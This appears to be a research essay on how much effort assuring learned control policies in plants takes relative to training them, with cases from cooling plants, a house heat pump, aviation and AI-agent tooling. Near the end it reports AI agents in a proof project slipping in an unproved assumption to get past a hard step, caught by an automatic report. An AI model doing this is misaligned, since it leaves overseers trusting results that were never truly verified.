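To detect this, the team wrote model unit tests, which change one setting and compare the predicted effect with the effect engineers expect. For example, in one plant's records, two chillers used more power than one at a cooling load of about 700 kilowatts, but less at about 2,800. A test could start with a low load and two chillers running, change the number of chillers to one, and check that the predicted energy use falls.

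The team collected a few dozen such relationships from experts and plant data, then combined the tests into one score:

M = mean over relationships r of [ mean over data points d of |p − a| / n_r ]

Here p is the predicted change, a is the expected change, and n_r puts different relationships on a common scale. Suppose switching off a chiller should save 50 kilowatts and n_r is 40. A model that predicts a 45-kilowatt saving scores 0.125, while one that ignores the number of chillers predicts no change and scores 1.25. Lower scores are better, and this score became the main factor in deciding whether to release a new model.

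The tests also changed how the team trained the model. The team cut the 176 available measurements to 50 and gave groups of predictions their own inputs, which lowered ordinary accuracy but improved test scores. When the model still misjudged the effect of the condenser pumps, they discarded the rule-based controller's records and trained only on BCOOLER's own data, although there was about ten times less of it.

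A test can cover only a relationship that someone thought to write down, and BCOOLER learned one that no rule had included. At one plant, the chillers' sensors read about 1°C higher than the main supply sensor, so BCOOLER set the chillers about 1°C above the supply limit and still kept the supply water just within it. This saved energy, but if a technician recalibrated the chillers' sensors, the same setting would make the water too warm until the policy adapted. Someone therefore has to coordinate ordinary maintenance with the policy for as long as it runs.

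### Sorting the tasks

| Task in the cooling project | Purpose | When it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the algorithm | Training | Mostly once |
| Retraining the networks | Training | Every day |
| Cleaning data and choosing measurements | Both | At each site, then whenever sensors fail |
| Writing and correcting the limits | Mostly assurance | At each site |
| Writing the model unit tests | Both | Partly once, partly at each site |
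| Building the switch and automatic removal | Assurance | Once, then adapted to each site |
| Running the alternating-day trial | Both, since it checked the policy and supplied new training data | At each site |

The ratio of assurance effort to training effort depends heavily on how shared work is counted, because so much of the work serves both purposes. Suppose a project takes 200 staff-days, of which 30 go only to training, 70 only to assurance and 100 to both. Assurance takes about half as much effort as training if the shared work counts as training, and nearly six times as much if it counts as assurance. A developer and a safety assessor could honestly quote these two different figures for the same project.

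### Hours of training, months of project

The evidence supports the claim that training is a small part of the work in calendar time. *State-Space Model-Enabled Reinforcement Learning for Magnetic Configuration Control on EXL-50U* (2026) reports a training run of 30 to 40 minutes on one graphics card for EXL-50U, a Chinese fusion machine. Other tokamak policies took 10 to 40 hours to train. At Yokkaichi, about 17 months passed between the start of the project and closed-loop operation, including six months of advisory operation.

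The fusion paper contrasts its half-hour of computer time with the days or weeks of engineers' time that tuning a conventional controller on site typically takes. The half-hour excludes the work of building the plasma model, and the policy, like a conventional controller, still needs tests on the machine.

*Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports working time and computing time separately for a robot that learns to open a drawer. Collecting 200 demonstrations on the real robot took about two working days. Reinforcement learning in a simulator took 9.43 hours on two processors, with nobody present, and let the robot do better with only 20 demonstrations. The team had to set up the simulator first, but used it for four tasks. None of this time was spent showing that the robot was safe near people.

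Whether assurance takes more computing than training depends on the method. Jang and colleagues' method for approving policies needs at least 250,000 simulated runs for calibration, which could easily take more computing than training one small policy. A developer who relies on interlocks and site tests instead may need hardly any computing for assurance.

### A house with a record of staff time

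The most detailed labour figures come from a much smaller system, the heat pump of an occupied house in Indiana. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) describes running it for a month with each method. Doctoral students did most of the work, each deploying an advanced controller for the first time.

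| Work | Model predictive control | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Databases, software and sensors | About 150 student-days | Reused |
| Developing the controller for the first house | About 40 student-days | About 45 student-days |
| Sensors and connections for another house (estimate) | 4 engineer-days | 4 engineer-days |
| Setting up the controller in another house (estimate) | 5 engineer-days | 2 engineer-days |

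The largest item, at nearly 80 per cent of the first project, was infrastructure that any advanced controller would have needed. This weakens the idea that a project is a little training and a lot of assurance. Some of the work that people attribute to assuring a learned policy would also be needed for a conventional controller, so a fair comparison should count only the work that the learned policy adds.

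Safety work in the house was fairly simple. The team set a floor of 17°C for the thermostat and first trained the policy to imitate the existing controller. They also recommend checking that the thermostat has accepted each command, which protects the house and keeps lost commands from entering the training data as if they had been carried out.

The learned policy took less effort to set up but was less comfortable. It kept the house cooler, and occupants reported discomfort three times. It saved 21 per cent of the energy, compared with 18 per cent for model predictive control. After adjusting for indoor temperature, the savings were 8 and 11 per cent respectively. Neither difference between the methods was statistically significant. More work on comfort might have used up some of the three days that reinforcement learning was expected to save.

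Keeping the policy running also took a lot of effort. Failed connections or measurements interrupted it five times in the month, and each repair took between half a day and two days. Even at half a day each, repairs at that rate would take 30 days a year, compared with an estimated six days to install the policy in another house. A commercial product would presumably fail less often.

These figures don't separate assurance from training, and a house has no toxic gas or high-pressure vessels. The hazard study, shutdown tests and staff drills that a chemical plant needs would add assurance work without lengthening training. Assurance effort depends more on what the policy could damage than on the size of its network.

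### Certified aviation software

Assurance can take a large share of development cost when failure could kill many people, as in aviation. Brat's NASA paper *Reducing V&V cost of flight critical systems* puts verification and validation at 75 per cent of the cost of developing aircraft software, but gives no source for the figure.

*ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a software verification tool, cites figures of more than $25 million and at least five years for certifying a complex system at the most demanding level. *Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics* (2017) estimates from experience that low-level tests take two days per function. At that rate, a program with 500 functions would need 1,000 working days for those tests alone.

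Better methods reduce the work of verification but don't eliminate it. According to *Software is infrastructure* (2025), Airbus replaced many tests of small program units with mathematical proofs, and industry surveys report typical savings of 30 to 50 per cent from such methods. If those savings applied to all verification, verification's share of the total would fall from 75 per cent to between 60 and 68 per cent.

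This ratio doesn't transfer directly to a plant. It compares verification with writing requirements and code, whereas training replaces much of the coding with computation. Most learned policies in plants also stay outside the safety function, so nobody certifies them to aviation's highest level. If a company put a policy inside a safety function, assurance might take more effort than in aviation, because engineers have no accepted method for certifying a large network.

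### The second site and the twentieth

Reusing checks from one site can considerably reduce the work at the next. At their first cooling plant, Luo and colleagues found missing data, stuck sensors, impossible readings, sudden jumps and mismatched units. They compiled these problems into a checklist, which made checking the second plant's data much quicker, though they don't say by how much.

The average effort per site over y years is

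A / n + B + y · C

where A is the one-off work, n the number of sites, B the work at each site and C the recurring work there each year. Adding sites reduces only the first term. The algorithm and testing software mostly belong to A. The values of the limits, the hazard study and the training of local staff belong to B, and tests after each change belong to C.

Reusing a policy across sites can reduce the total effort per site while increasing the share spent on assurance, because training is easier to share between sites than assurance. Suppose a developer spends 200 days on training and 100 on assurance before the first installation, and each site then adds 5 days of training and 20 of assurance. After one site, assurance has taken about 0.6 times as much effort as training. After 20 sites, it has taken about 1.7 times as much, while the average total effort per site has fallen from 325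 days to 40.

Unit tests can be reused only between similar sites. Two plants with the same chillers can share many tests, such as the one for running two chillers at low load, but the load above which a second chiller is worth running may differ. A developer who copies that threshold without checking it saves a day of work but may approve a bad model.

Companies that use a simulator have more to adapt. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) describes a factory deployment for which engineers calibrated a simulator with real data, and notes the modelling and validation effort this required. They also restricted the policy to fixed steps between setpoints. This made operation more stable but limited how much the policy could optimise, a drawback that a count of working hours would not include.

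### What AI agents can take over

Much of assurance work is writing models, tests and proofs, which AI agents now do quickly. *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira, 2026) tested whether agents could build simulators from written descriptions of manufacturing systems. The stronger of two models produced a valid simulator in 93 of 108 attempts, typically in about two minutes and for about a dollar.

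In a harder test, agents rebuilt a simulation of a robotic welding workshop and used it to run an experiment and an optimisation. This took about one and a half to three hours and cost about $20 to $50 with the researchers' own simulator, and less with ordinary code. The researchers estimate that an engineer would need about two weeks to build and debug such a model.

The errors were hard to detect. In 30 of the 243 attempts at the smaller tasks, the simulator ran normally but gave wrong answers. One common mistake was to count an operator as busy during a break. Checking that the simulator ran caught none of these errors. Checking its behaviour caught 16 of the 30, but also wrongly flagged 21 of the 207 valid simulators.

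Comparing independently built models proved more useful. Three agents' models of the workshop agreed with one another but not with the published expert model, and this disagreement led the researchers to discover that the expert model reserved the wrong crane. Building a second model as a check used to take a lot of work, but agents reduce that work enough to make the check practical.

These simulators track parts moving and queuing through a factory. Agents are also starting to work on simulations of chemical processes, which track temperatures and pressures instead. *CRAFTS* (2026) has agents build and repair these simulations, with fixed software checks before a model is accepted. *An LLM-Driven Workflow for Automated Process Control Strategy Generation and Tuning* (2026) aims to generate the controller, the test scenarios and the evaluation from a process model. In both cases, people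 still have to compare the simulator with the plant.

Agents can also reduce the work of redoing a proof after a change. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), researchers used agents to prove the correctness of xv6, a small operating system for teaching. The project took 102 days and 6,058 human prompts, and cost less than $3,000 in AI subscriptions, plus server rental. When the system's code changed, the agents typically repaired the proofs in 35 minutes with two prompts, though one repair took 12 hours.

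People still had to check what the agents had proved. An automatic report exposed one agent's use of an unproved assumption to get past a difficult step. Another proof was supposed to show that files survive a crash, but it relied on the assumption that every restart began with a fresh disk. The agents had recorded this in a long design note that the researchers hadn't read in full. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) similarly observes that AI has reduced the work of producing proofs but not, by itself, the work of establishing that they can be trusted. It also argues that automatic proof checking makes fast AI-written work usable.

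How much staff time agents save a plant depends on how much of its assurance work is writing software. Suppose assurance takes 100 staff-days, including 40 for building a simulator and writing tests. If agents cut those 40 days to 4 but people need 10 more to check the results, the total falls to 74. Agents can't shorten a hot season that the policy has to run through, or agree with a plant manager on which limit to relax.

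### Records that would settle the ratio

Developers and operating companies could largely settle how assurance effort compares with training effort by keeping ordinary timesheets. They would mark each task as training, assurance, both or general infrastructure, and as one-off, site-specific or recurring. They would record computing and waiting time separately from staff hours, so that nobody adds them together.

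The records should cover at least the first year of operation, including every retraining and repair. They should also cover a similar plant that received a new conventional controller, to show which tasks the learned policy added. Records from a dozen plants with different hazards would be more informative than records from a dozen similar office buildings.

Recording shared work in its own column would prevent the argument over how to count it. If the hours spent only on assurance exceed those for training and shared work combined, assurance takes more effort however the shared hours are assigned. If the hours spent only on training exceed the other two combined, the claim is wrong for that plant. The 200-day example meets neither condition, so the answer there would be a range.
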